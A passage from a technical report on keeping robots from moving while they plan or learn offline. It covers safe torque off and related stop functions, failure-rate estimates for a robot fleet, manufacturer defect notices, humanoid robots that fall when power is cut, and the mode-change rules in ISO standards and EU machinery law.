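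### Other ways to stop a joint

The machinery standards sort stops into three categories. Category 0 removes power at once, category 1 stops the machine under control and then removes power, and category 2 stops it and keeps the power on. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches these to the drive functions safe torque off (STO), safe stop 1 (SS1) and safe stop 2 (SS2).

Safe torque off (STO) does not brake, so a moving motor coasts. ABB's *Drives deliver safety for food and beverage machinery* gives the extreme example of a large sugar centrifuge, which could keep spinning for up to an hour. Safe stop 1 (SS1) slows the motor before applying STO. In the least strict of the three versions that the IEC standard allows, the drive starts braking and removes torque after a fixed delay, without checking the speed. A robot needs SS1 if it might receive the lockout command while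 moving, but has little need of it if it parks before planning or learning offline.

SS2 stops the joint and holds it in place with the motor powered, while a safety function monitors its position. An arm could therefore keep holding a mug while the robot plans or learns offline. However, the transistors are still switching, so a stray command can start a movement, and the monitor reacts only once the joint has left its permitted range. If the joint is turning at 90 degrees a second and takes 50 milliseconds to stop after leaving that range, it travels another 4.5 degrees, or about 8 cm at the end of a one-metre arm.

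| Method | A joint that is moving | Can the joint hold a load? | What stays live |
|---|---|---|---|
| STO | Coasts | Only with a brake | Drive, computer and sensors |
| SS1 | Slows, then loses torque | Only with a brake | Drive, computer and sensors |
| SS2 | Slows, then holds its position | Yes | Everything, including the motor |
| Contactors between the supply and the drive | Coasts after the drive's stored charge drains | Only with a brake | Anything with a separate supply |
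| Holding brake alone | Stops by friction, which wears the brake | Yes, up to the brake's limit | Everything, so the motor can push against the brake |
| Unplugging the robot and removing its battery | Coasts after stored charge drains | Only with a brake | Nothing, once stored charge has drained |

Before drives had STO, engineers cut power to the motor with contactors, heavy switches that an electromagnet closes. Contacts can weld together, so a safety function typically needs two contactors in series and a circuit that checks both. An ordinary contactor relies on alternating current, which falls to zero many times a second, to put out the arc between its opening contacts. But when a drive runs a motor slowly, its output is close to direct current. Control Techniques warns that the arc in contactors between the drive and the motor can then persist and weld both shut.

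One advantage of contactors is that they physically separate the circuit. A servo-inverter manual, *Electrical installation*, says an emergency stop requires this separation, which STO alone does not provide. Control Techniques is less strict and says STO might form part of an emergency stop, depending on the standards for the application.

STO is complemented by holding brakes, most of which, on robot joints, grip by spring force and need current to release, so they close when the power fails. Schneider Electric notes in its STO guidance that they take a moment to close. A load in free fall drops about 5 cm in a tenth of a second, although a geared arm usually falls more slowly.

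Unplugging the robot cuts power to its onboard computer as well as its motors, unless the computer has its own supply. The position of a mechanical switch can also be misleading. *NEMA 300 Size 4 Enclosed Starters with 1494U-200A disconnects Product Notice*, from the electrical equipment distributor Border States, warns that certain Rockwell motor starters may stay energized with the handle at OFF. Anyone about to touch the conductors should measure the voltage first.

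### What STO leaves open

STO only removes torque, and only from motors whose drives have the function. According to Schneider Electric's guidance, the mains voltage and the drive's internal supply remain present. STO therefore doesn't make it safe to open the drive. Repair work comes under separate lockout rules, which a later section covers.

Gravity and springs can still move the machine with torque off. Kollmorgen warns that a vertical load could fall and recommends a mechanical block. The example circuits in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), published for Germany's accident insurers, assume that the machine is safe without power. Engineers call such a machine fail-passive. An arm resting in a cradle usually qualifies, but a standing legged robot does not.

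STO on every joint would not stop a rehearsal program from closing a pneumatic gripper, because an ordinary electrical output opens the gripper's air valve. The lockout would also need to cover the air supply, and its designer would have to check what the gripper does when the pressure drops.

A policy that controls a conveyor, a powered door or a second robot over a network can still move that machine while the robot's own arm has no torque. Each of those machines needs its own lockout, or the rehearsal program must have no way to send it commands.

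SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function* warns that, with some settings, the motor may restart as soon as the 24-volt signal returns and STO ends. If the controller still holds a target left over from rehearsal, the joint will move towards it. The standards on mode changes contain the rules for preventing such restarts.

### The movement that a double fault can cause

Even with STO active, a permanent-magnet motor can move a little if an upper transistor on one wire and a lower transistor on another both fail and stay on. Current then flows steadily through the windings and creates a magnetic field in a fixed direction. The rotor turns until its magnets line up with the field, then stops.

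The shaft can turn at most 180 degrees divided by the number of pole pairs. Schneider Electric gives 60 degrees for a motor with three pole pairs and 45 degrees for one with four. An induction motor, which has no permanent magnets, produces no torque from this fault.

How far a robot's joint moves depends on the gearing. With a 100-to-1 gearbox, a 60-degree turn of the motor moves the joint 0.6 degrees, or about 1 cm at the end of a one-metre arm. With the low gearing that many legged robots use, say 9 to 1, the joint turns 6.7 degrees, or nearly 12 cm at the same distance, which is enough to trap a finger.

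Both transistors must fail during the same lockout. If one fails earlier, the drive will trip or destroy the transistor the next time it runs, which exposes the fault. Control Techniques considers the risk significant only where a drive stays disabled for weeks or months. In a robot that rehearses at night and works by day, a failed transistor would show up the next morning.

### What PL and SIL measure

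Engineers grade safety functions on two scales. Performance levels (PL) run from a to e, and safety integrity levels (SIL) run from 1 to 4, though machinery standards stop at 3. Each grade corresponds to a range of PFH (dangerous failures per hour). PL d and SIL 2 both cover 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, or one dangerous failure every 1 to 10 million hours. PL e and SIL 3 both cover 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷.

Manufacturers often state much lower figures for the drive itself. Control Techniques gives 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. ABB's figures run from 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, depending on how many inverter modules the drive contains. Danfoss' *Sicherheitsfunktionen STO und SS1* gives about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a drive rated only PL d and SIL 2. That PFH is more than 30 times lower than the lowest in the range for its grade. The drive isn't graded higher because a grade also depends on the circuit's structure, its diagnostics and how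 carefully it was designed.

For a fleet of 10,000 robots that each rehearse for eight hours a night, these rates work out as follows:

10,000 robots × 8 hours × 365 nights = 29.2 million hours a year

| Basis | PFH | Expected failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| PL d or SIL 2 range | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 to 29 |
| PL e or SIL 3 range | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 to 3 |
| One Danfoss drive per robot | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.09 |
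| One Control Techniques drive per robot | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02 |
| One ABB drive per robot | 0.5 to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 to 0.003 |

A robot has several drives, and a failure in any of them can leave a joint free to move. Six drives at Control Techniques' rate have a combined rate of 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which raises the fleet's figure to about 0.14 failures a year. The switch, the safety controller and the wiring can also fail, which adds to the total. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is therefore a fairly cautious assumption for a complete lockout, and would mean about three failures a year across the fleet.

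Manufacturers calculate these PFH values under stated assumptions. ABB, for instance, assumes a particular pattern of temperatures over the year and considers one failure at a time, noting that "no accumulated failures have been analyzed". Considering single failures is reasonable if the diagnostics catch the first fault before a second occurs, which is another reason to switch the STO input regularly.

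### From a failed lockout to a moving robot

A failed lockout doesn't move a robot. Some command also has to reach the drive while the lockout is out of order, so the number of unwanted movements should be much smaller than the number of failures. An estimate needs several inputs, all of them assumptions chosen for illustration:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Rehearsal time in the fleet | 29.2 million hours a year |
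| PFH of each complete lockout | 10⁻⁷ |
| Stray commands that would move a robot | One per 1,000 hours of rehearsal |
| Time between tests of the lockout | 24 hours |
| Quality of the test | Finds every failure, and staff repair the robot before it rehearses again |
| Link between stray commands and lockout failures | None |

Without a lockout, every stray command moves a robot, so a rate of one per 1,000 hours causes 29,200 unwanted movements a year across the fleet. A single software bug could cause more errors than that. In the earlier example of a race between two software tasks, about one mode switch in a hundred went wrong. If each robot made one such switch a night, the fleet would have 36,500 errors a year. Those errors occur during the change of mode, so the lockout has to engage before the software switches to rehearsal.

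With the lockout, a stray command matters only if the lockout has failed since its last test. If tests are 24 hours apart, an average of 12 hours will have passed since the last one:

chance that the lockout has failed = 10⁻⁷ per hour × 12 hours = 1.2 in a million

expected movements = 29,200 × 1.2 in a million = about 0.035 a year

That is one unwanted movement in the whole fleet every 28 years or so.

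This result depends heavily on testing. If staff tested the lockouts once a year, the average time since the last test would be 4,380 hours, and the expected number would rise to about 13 movements a year, assuming nobody noticed the failures between tests. Testing just before each eight-hour rehearsal, rather than just after it, lowers the expected number from 0.058 to about 0.012 movements a year. A suitable test would engage the lockout, command a small movement with nobody in reach and confirm that the joint stays still. The drive's diagnostics would still be needed, because the joint will stay still even if one of the two channels has failed.

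### How a shared cause spoils the product

This calculation, like the earlier one for PX4's two barriers, holds only if the failures are independent. If one stray command in 1,000 came from an event that also disabled the lockout, that cause alone would produce about 29 unwanted movements a year across the fleet, more than 800 times the earlier estimate. Even at one in a million, it would add 0.029 movements a year and nearly double the total. Lowering the PFH would not prevent these movements, because they don't depend on random failures in the circuit.

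Some shared causes of failure are physical. Schneider Electric warns that a damaged cable can connect both STO signals to an outside voltage, which disables both channels. If the same cable carried motor commands, the damage might corrupt those too. Nanotec, which makes small motor controllers, warns that overheating can damage the electronics of both the controller and its STO function.

Control Techniques notes that when several drives share one STO line, a fault in one drive could enable all of them, although it considers this highly unlikely. It recommends no more than 12 drives on a line where the system needs SIL 3. A humanoid with 29 joints would therefore need at least three lines if it used these drives.

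The computer that runs the rehearsal is probably the worst shared cause of failure in a rehearsing robot. If it also controls the safe torque off (STO) input, one software error could release the lockout and send the motors a command meant only for the rehearsal. This could happen even if the STO circuit worked correctly and had a very low probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). A separate safety controller or a physical switch should hold the lockout, and the rehearsal program should have no way to release it.

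### Defects that manufacturers have reported

PFH covers random hardware failures, such as a worn-out component, but not systematic failures, which result from mistakes in the design or firmware. According to the IEC standard, protection against systematic failures usually cannot be quantified, so manufacturers' notices are some of the best evidence about them.

Rockwell Automation's *Kinetix 6200 and 6500 Safe Speed Control Module Unexpected Motion* (2020) describes a defect in two drive modules. If a motor came to rest immediately before a request for SS1 or SS2, it could move briefly before a fault was reported. Rockwell found the defect in testing, corrected it with new firmware and told customers to use STO in the meantime. It also said the product's safety functionality was not affected, which is surprising given that the motor could move during a safe stop. A robot that drives into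 its dock, stops and immediately requests a lockout for rehearsal could easily meet these conditions.

Lenze's *Holding brake* describes a fault in how some drives coordinated safe torque off (STO) with a brake. In some firmware versions, an optional setting made the motor slow down under control before the drive switched off. If STO engaged during that slowdown, the motor lost torque at once, but the drive did not apply the brake until the machine had come to rest. A hanging load could have fallen until it hit a mechanical stop. Lenze fixed the newer version of the product but planned no correction for the older one, and it recommends a second, independent system for hoists.

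A third fault involved a firmware update. Kollmorgen's *AKD Field Notice* (2017) warns that if a drive restarts after an interrupted update, its backup firmware may release the holding brake. The company advised customers to secure the load or disconnect the motor before updating.

The tools that program a safety controller can also have defects. In a safety advisory, Rockwell Automation describes a sequence of steps that could leave a project file in a state that caused anomalous behaviour. The steps include compacting the file and then generating its safety signature, a code that identifies the approved program. Even a faultless STO circuit will not cut torque if the controller fails to switch off the circuit's input.

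None of these notices describes an STO circuit that left torque on the motor after its input switched off, which is mildly reassuring. But a few notices cannot establish a failure rate, since they don't show how many devices were in service or how many faults went unreported. They do suggest that firmware and brakes deserve as much attention as the STO circuit. In the Lenze and Kollmorgen cases, the danger came from a load that gravity could move. An arm already resting on a support would have stayed in place.

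## Robots that fall when power is removed

A standing humanoid stays up because its leg motors keep making small corrections, so safe torque off would make it fall. Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) call this problem the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, because conventional safety circuits are designed for fail-passive machines, which are safe once power is removed. They built a work cell to find out which part of a humanoid's emergency stop current standards cannot cover.

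### The Siemens work cell

The robot is a G1 EDU, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. It walks between two stations beside a conveyor, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube. Its workspace measures about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain (a row of light beams between two posts) guards the open side.

The emergency stop works in three stages:

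1. **Detection.** Someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop button, and a safety-rated input module registers it.
2. **Evaluation.** A safety controller outside the robot processes the signal and sends a stop message over a wireless safety network.
3. **Reaction.** A program on the robot's own computer receives the message and commands the walking software to halt. The robot ends up standing still, with its motors on.

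The robot stays halted until an operator clears the curtain or releases the button, then acknowledges the stop on a panel. If the wireless messages stop arriving, a timer runs out and triggers the same standing halt.

In an ordinary robot cell, a pair of contactors would cut the power in the third stage. Ding and colleagues left them out because the robot could fall onto the person who triggered the stop. Even during a standing halt, braking too hard can topple the robot, and if the stop message arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to place that foot before it can stand still.

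Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the halt to a category 1 stop. It looks closer to category 2 because the motors stay on afterwards, but they leave the classification open until someone verifies how the robot stops internally.

### Which stages have a failure rate

Engineers use ISO 13849-1, a standard for rating the safety controls of machines, to calculate the PFH from the circuit's redundancy, the life of its parts, the share of dangerous faults its diagnostics detect and its resistance to shared causes of failure. Ding and colleagues have not yet calculated this for their own cell. They illustrate the method with figures from a Siemens example of a conventional emergency stop, which has the same three stages.

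| Stage | PFH in the conventional example | Equivalent in the humanoid cell | Can engineers assess the equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Light curtain, button and input module | Yes |
| Evaluation | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller | Yes |
| Reaction | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, for two contactors | The robot's computer and balancing software | Not yet |
| Whole stop | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | All of the above | Not yet |

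The conventional stop reaches PL e, the highest grade. The humanoid's stop has no grade because nobody has established how often its balancing software fails, what it does when a fault occurs or how many faults its diagnostics catch. The software is proprietary and runs on a commercial computer that isn't safety-rated, and no humanoid standard explains how to assess it.

A standing halt also has to keep working after the robot has stopped. Open contactors stay open without energy or computation, but a standing robot needs working sensors, software and motors until someone moves it to a support. A failure in any of them could make it fall.

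The robot takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to halt, far longer than the signalling before it. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole sequence at about 1.1 seconds. That total is consistent with the wireless delay they measured, at most 39 milliseconds. If the delay lasted the full 192 milliseconds that the timer allows, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

The difference in stopping time affects where the light curtain can go. The usual formula multiplies a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second by the stopping time, then adds an allowance for someone reaching through the beams. Without that allowance, a stopping time of 1.1 seconds requires a distance of about 1.8 metres, and 1.27 seconds requires about 2.0 metres. Both distances exceed the shorter side of the workspace, and the robot may also be walking towards the curtain.

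The team tested the halt by cutting communication in four ways: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, disconnecting the wired network link and stopping the safety controller. They tried each method three times. The robot came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The result is encouraging, but 12 successes do not rule out a true failure rate as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

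The team also planned trials in which someone crossed the curtain or pressed the button while the robot was walking or handling the cube. They left the reliability results, stopping distances and false alarms for a later study. They tested one robot doing one task in one small cell, so the timings may not apply elsewhere. Their main argument depends much less on the trials, because contactors have a known failure rate and the balancing software doesn't.

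### The unfinished standard and the makers' own stops

ISO 25785-1 is meant to provide the missing rules. According to ISO, the international standards body, it will cover industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have legs or balance on wheels. In mid-2026 the document was a committee draft under review. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That suggests publication in about mid-2028, after a wider vote and final approval.

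Koetsier wrote in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (October 2026) that the rules for humanoids without fences were "nowhere near ready", although makers hoped to remove the fences within 18 months. China's first six national humanoid standards take effect sooner, on 1 April 2027, with a recommended limit of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A speed limit makes a working robot less dangerous but doesn't stop it falling when it loses power.

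Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company developed the stop functions of Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. An early version had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if it lost communication with the controller. Later versions have an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop.

According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, Digit's onboard safety controller provides functions that meet PL d. That grade doesn't show how reliably the robot keeps its balance while stopping. Agility still kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

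Agility designed its newest model, Digit 5, to work without barriers. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, quotes the company describing a robot that responds to people by "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier than similar robots on wheels.

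Researchers are also trying to predict when a stop will succeed. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), which shares three authors with the Siemens study, describes a fallback controller that brings the robot to a stable posture. A neural network estimates whether the controller would still work from the robot's current position and movement, so that the controller can take over before a safe stop becomes impossible. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is a probability, not a certifiable guarantee.

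### Parking before removing torque

An emergency stop has to work at any moment, including when the robot is mid-step and carrying a box. Rehearsal, however, can wait until the robot has settled into a posture it can hold without power, and a lockout can then remove the torque. This avoids the fail-passive gap for most rehearsing robots, although the gap remains whenever the robot is working.

The robot still needs its balancing software to sit down. If sitting down takes 30 seconds and rehearsal lasts eight hours, the robot has to balance for about a thousandth of the time it would if it stood throughout.

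For a humanoid, the sequence could be:

1. **Empty the hands.** The robot puts down whatever it is carrying, and force sensors in its wrists confirm that nothing is left.
2. **Reach a support.** It sits, lies down, docks or hangs from a hoist. A switch in the seat or a load sensor in the hoist confirms that the support is taking the weight. Charging contacts aren't enough, because a standing robot can touch them too.
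3. **Go limp slowly.** The ordinary control software lowers the torque to zero over several seconds while the drives can still restore it. If the hips or torso move more than a degree or two, the torque comes back and the robot tries again.
4. **Lock out the motors.** A separate safety controller removes the torque only if the support sensor agrees, then checks that the drives report torque off. The emergency stop needs a separate route, since it has to work when the robot is nowhere near its seat.
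5. **Start rehearsing.** The rehearsal software waits for the safety controller's confirmation. The joint sensors stay on, so they can reveal a slip or a push.

The second and third steps prevent the worst outcome, which is removing torque from a robot that is only partly supported. If a 60-kilogram humanoid collapses and its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 410 joules. Settling two centimetres into a seat releases about 12 joules. The torso and arms also need support, or they could slump when the torque is removed.

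A parked humanoid can use the contactors that Ding and colleagues had to leave out. One pair in the battery supply could cut power to every joint. Alternatively, each drive could use safe torque off (STO). If each of 29 drives had the failure rate that Control Techniques gives for its own, their combined probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) would be about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, still within the range for PL e.

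Batteries supply direct current, so the contactors would need to be rated to extinguish a DC arc. Opening them after the robot has gone limp makes this easier, because the motors then draw almost no current. The computer needs its own power supply.

Agility Robotics already offers autonomous docking onto a charging station, and Digit 5 can sit. A maker would still have to show that the robot stays put in its dock or seat without torque.

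A drone on level ground is already parked, so the main danger is locking it out too early. If its autopilot wrongly detects a landing, removing motor power will make it crash. Switches in the landing legs that close under the drone's weight can check separately that it has landed, and speed sensors can confirm that the propellers have stopped. If the motor controllers have no STO, a person can pull a plug between the battery and the motors, which nobody can do by mistake in flight. A light drone may also need tying down against the wind. The forthcoming ISO 25785-1 won't cover these measures because it excludes airborne robots.

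An arm holding a load should put it down before its power is removed. Ding and colleagues warn that stopping a robot in the middle of handling may leave the workpiece in an uncertain state, but a scheduled rehearsal can start after the robot has finished. The arm can then lower itself into a cradle and go limp slowly, as the humanoid does.

If the arm has to stay raised, its brakes must hold it, and the robot can test them while the motors are still on. For example, a 5-kilogram load held 0.8 metres from a joint produces a torque of about 39 newton-metres, ignoring the arm's own weight. The motor could push against the closed brake until the brake resists 50 newton-metres. If the joint slips, the motor can catch the load and lower it; otherwise, the safety controller can remove the motor's torque. The gripper must also be able to hold the load without power or air pressure.

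### Robots that cannot park

Some robots may have to rehearse while standing, for example because there is no room for a seat. A partial lockout could help. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says a humanoid approaching a person should "power off parts of it". A rehearsing robot could lower its arms and then remove torque from them while its legs stay powered. The arms have to be lowered first because a sudden drop would shift the robot's weight.

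This lockout covers only the arms. An older, approved copy of the balancing policy could control the legs from a separate computer that accepts no commands from the rehearsal, so that the legs don't carry out imagined steps. A push or a sensor fault could still make the robot fall, and it couldn't use its arms to help it recover.

A robot carrying something can usually rehearse later. The difficult case is a robot that needs decision-time planning to work out where to put its load, perhaps a care robot supporting a patient. Its motors have to stay on, so it needs protections that work while the power is on. Melonee Wise, Agility's chief product officer in 2025, listed payload control among seven challenges humanoids must overcome before they can leave their work cells, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*.

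Robots on call have too little time to leave a lockout. A robot that must respond within five seconds cannot be parked without power if checking the area, restoring torque and standing up take 20 seconds. An owner with several robots can keep some on call while others rehearse under lockout.

Claims Journal reports that Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine, so a robot working around the clock would spend about 2.2 hours a day in its dock, spread over 14 or 15 visits. If it rehearsed on every visit, someone or something would have to re-enable it 14 or 15 times a day instead of once, and each time a leftover command could move it. For a robot this busy, it would be safer to send its recordings to a server and train the policy there.

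## What safety standards require when a machine changes mode

Taking a robot out of a lockout is a change of mode. Long before robots learned from rollouts, standards bodies wrote rules for mode changes in presses, machine tools and factory robots, which can injure someone if they move when the operator only meant to change a setting.

Four international standards contain most of these rules. ISO 10218-1:2025 covers industrial robots, IEC 60204-1 the electrical equipment of machines, ISO 13849-1 their safety controls, and ISO 14118 the prevention of unexpected start-up. They require somebody to select a mode, reset the safeguards and give a start command as three separate acts before a stopped machine moves.

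### Select, reset, start

The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, describes the mode selector as a switch that locks in each position, such as one whose key can be removed in every position, with each position selecting exactly one mode. A maker may use access codes instead, provided they restrict who can use certain functions. For a robot planning or learning offline, a key is better because a person can take it away, while software on the robot might be able to read and enter a code. Neither a key nor a code helps if someone leaves the selector in the wrong position.

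Under IEC 60204-1, selecting a mode must not start the machine. Turning the key from manual to automatic changes which commands the controller accepts, but the arm should stay still until someone gives a separate start command.

ISO 13849-1 requires that when a safeguard such as a gate switch stops a machine, the stop lasts until it is safe to restart. If the risk assessment calls for it, a person must then confirm that it is safe with a manual reset, which needs its own hand-operated device and works only while all the safeguards are working. The reset does not start the machine but prepares the control system to accept a start command. In the 2015 edition, the control responds when the person releases the button, so a taped-down button cannot keep resetting the machine. The button must also be outside the danger zone and placed so that the person using it can see that nobody is inside.

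ISO 14118 treats a start-up as unexpected if it results from a control fault, an accidental touch, the return of power or an outside influence such as gravity. The first edition (ISO, 2000) has separate clauses on preventing accidental start commands (6.2), which a software mode flag does, and on preventing those commands from starting the machine (6.3), which safe torque off (STO) does. Clause 6.4 covers the automatic monitoring of a category 2 stop, which an arm needs if it rehearses while holding a load.

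ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risks, notes that even an automatic start in normal operation may be unexpected to the operator. For example, a robot that starts at 06:00 as programmed can still hit someone who didn't know the schedule.

CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of ISO 10218-1, has a clause for each of these subjects:

| Rule | Clause in ISO 10218-1:2025 | Related clause elsewhere | Effect on a rehearsing robot |
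|---|---|---|---|
| The selector locks, with one mode per position | 5.2.7 | IEC 60204-1:2016, 9.2.3.5 | Staff can lock the mode and keep the key |
| Selecting a mode starts nothing, and starting takes a separate command | 5.2.7 and 5.2.9 | IEC 60204-1:2016, 9.2.3.5 | Turning the key in the morning does not move the arm |
| A manual reset is deliberate and starts nothing | 5.5.2 | ISO 13849-1:2015, 5.2.2 | Ending the lockout and starting work are separate acts |
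| The machine does not start unexpectedly | 5.2.2 | ISO 14118, clause 6 | A leftover command must not cause movement |
| Returning power does not cause a dangerous restart | 5.1.10 and 5.5.2 | IEC 60204-1:2016, 7.5 | A power cut at night does not end the lockout |

These rules all govern whether and when the machine moves. They don't require a check that the program that starts is good, so they help with the first of the two guarantees (no motion during rehearsal) but hardly at all with the second.

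### What the 2025 revision changed

In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, who sits on the ISO robotics committee, describes the revision of the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1. The new edition changed or added to the requirements on start interlocks, restart interlocks and resets, and it has an annex on how to build these functions. A start interlock keeps a machine from starting by itself when its power comes on. A restart interlock keeps it from starting by itself after a safeguard has stopped it. The IEC's standard for light curtains and similar devices defines a restart interlock as also preventing this after a change of operating mode.

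Another addition is a safety function called normal stop, for everyday occasions such as the end of a shift. It must stop the robot safely, for instance without dropping the load, and the committee hopes it will discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch. Normal stop also suits parking a robot for overnight training.

The revision also changed how reliable these functions must be. The 2011 edition required PL d for safety functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, the new standards set a default for each function, and a designer can depart from it after a fuller risk assessment. They also create a class of very weak robots that usually need only PL b, which has a limit on the rate of dangerous failures ten times as high as PL d's. Compliance with ISO 10218 is therefore weaker evidence of a particular lockout's reliability than it used to be, and a buyer should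 ask for the lockout's own rating.

In September 2026 the European Union listed both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards. Authorities presume that a machine built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) made the listing under the old Machinery Directive and took effect on 7 September. It also repeals the whole list on 20 January 2027, when a new law replaces the directive, so the presumption will last 135 days unless the standards are listed under the new law. The European Commission's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from an April meeting of machinery experts, describe the first list under that law as a priority.

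ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, doesn't cover every robot that might plan or learn offline. It counts warehouses and logistics sites as industrial environments but excludes consumer products, service robots in public places and the travel of mobile platforms. For a wheeled robot with an arm, the standard covers the arm, but the maker has to look elsewhere for rules about the base's movement.

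### No standard mode for rehearsal

ANSI lists automatic, manual reduced speed and manual high speed as the modes in ISO 10218-1:2025. None of these is a mode for rehearsal or for training on the robot, and IEC 60204-1, ISO 13849-1 and ISO 14118 do not define one either. Many robots have a "teach" mode, but despite its name, this is a manual mode in which a person moves the arm to a series of positions and records them.

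Manual reduced speed mode comes closest to the protection rehearsal needs. The robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while a person holds an enabling switch in its middle position. Releasing the switch or squeezing it harder, as a frightened person might, stops the robot. If nobody is holding the switch, the arm should stay still whatever commands the rehearsal software sends. Safe torque off (STO) adds a second barrier against movement.

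The drawback is that someone has to select the mode each evening and change it back each morning. A robot that parks itself on a schedule is better suited to automatic mode with a stop that the safety controller maintains all night. The selector then stays in automatic, so all of the protection depends on the stop.

A manufacturer could also add a rehearsal position to the selector, since the rules require one mode per position but don't limit the number of modes. The manufacturer would have to define what the mode permits, most obviously that the computer and sensors run while every actuator has no energy. The label would tell staff more clearly than "automatic" that the robot should not move. The definition would be worth standardizing, because otherwise "rehearsal" might mean torque off on one manufacturer's robot and a software flag on another's.

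### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* replaces the directive from 20 January 2027 and covers machinery sold or put into service in the EU. It turns several of the rules above into legal requirements. A selected mode must override every other mode except the emergency stop. Where modes need different protective measures, the machine must have a selector that locks in each position, or another method that limits certain functions to certain operators.

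The Regulation also requires that a machine start, restart after any stoppage, or significantly change its operating conditions only when someone deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose. A machine in automatic mode may do these things without intervention, such as restarting unattended in the morning, but only if this does not lead to a hazardous situation.

Stopping normally means cutting the energy to the actuators. If a machine has to keep its actuators powered while stopped, as a standing humanoid does, the control system must monitor and maintain the stop.

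The law also mentions a "learning phase", but as a period rather than a mode. Under one provision, the maker sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during the learning phase. If training could raise the warehouse arm's speed limit, the design would break this rule.

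A second provision, later in the same section, repeats the ban without mentioning safety functions. It can be read narrowly, as still concerning only safety limits. The wording also allows a broader reading, in which every retrained policy is a change the machine has made to its own rules, and the maker must prevent any change that could be dangerous. That would make the second guarantee, no dangerous motion from what the robot learned, a legal duty, although nobody can currently prove it for a large policy.

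A maker can satisfy much of either reading by keeping speed and workspace limits in a safety controller that the training software cannot write to. This also helps meet another requirement, that a self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. However, these limits don't stop a policy from gripping a glass jar too hard.

The European Union treats learned safety functions more strictly than other learned behaviour. Its list of products needing special assessment includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. A notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved for the purpose, must assess these products, so the maker cannot simply declare that they comply.

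A learned safety filter would fall into this category if the maker relied on it to protect people and it kept changing with experience. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a filter that the maker trained once and then froze. A policy that learns to pick objects doesn't qualify merely because it learns, since it performs no safety function, and an STO circuit doesn't qualify because it learns nothing. Makers therefore have good reason to keep the lockout simple and free of learning.

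Under the Regulation, a substantial modification can bring new legal duties, but the term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. Nightly retraining that the manufacturer designed is therefore not a substantial modification in itself. However, the manufacturer's original risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. An owner who adds overnight training to a robot sold with a fixed program is making a change the manufacturer did not plan. That change could count as substantial if it creates a new hazard that calls for extra guards.

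This law excludes machinery built specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so it does not cover many of the robots in research papers.

The rules on AI in machinery will change again under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026. Before the amendment, makers of machines with an AI safety function would have had to follow both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, says the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for such functions.

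The Commission must still transfer the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation's safety annex, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from Germany's commission on occupational safety standards, reports that this change was contentious for a long time. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note written before the final vote, expected the new machinery rules by 2 August 2028. A maker who designs a learned safety filter in 2027 may therefore have to meet requirements that don't exist when the design begins.

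### AI inside and outside the safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report on using AI around safety functions. It sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the safety function, and its categories work well for a robot that plans or learns offline.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the warehouse arm |
|---|---|---|
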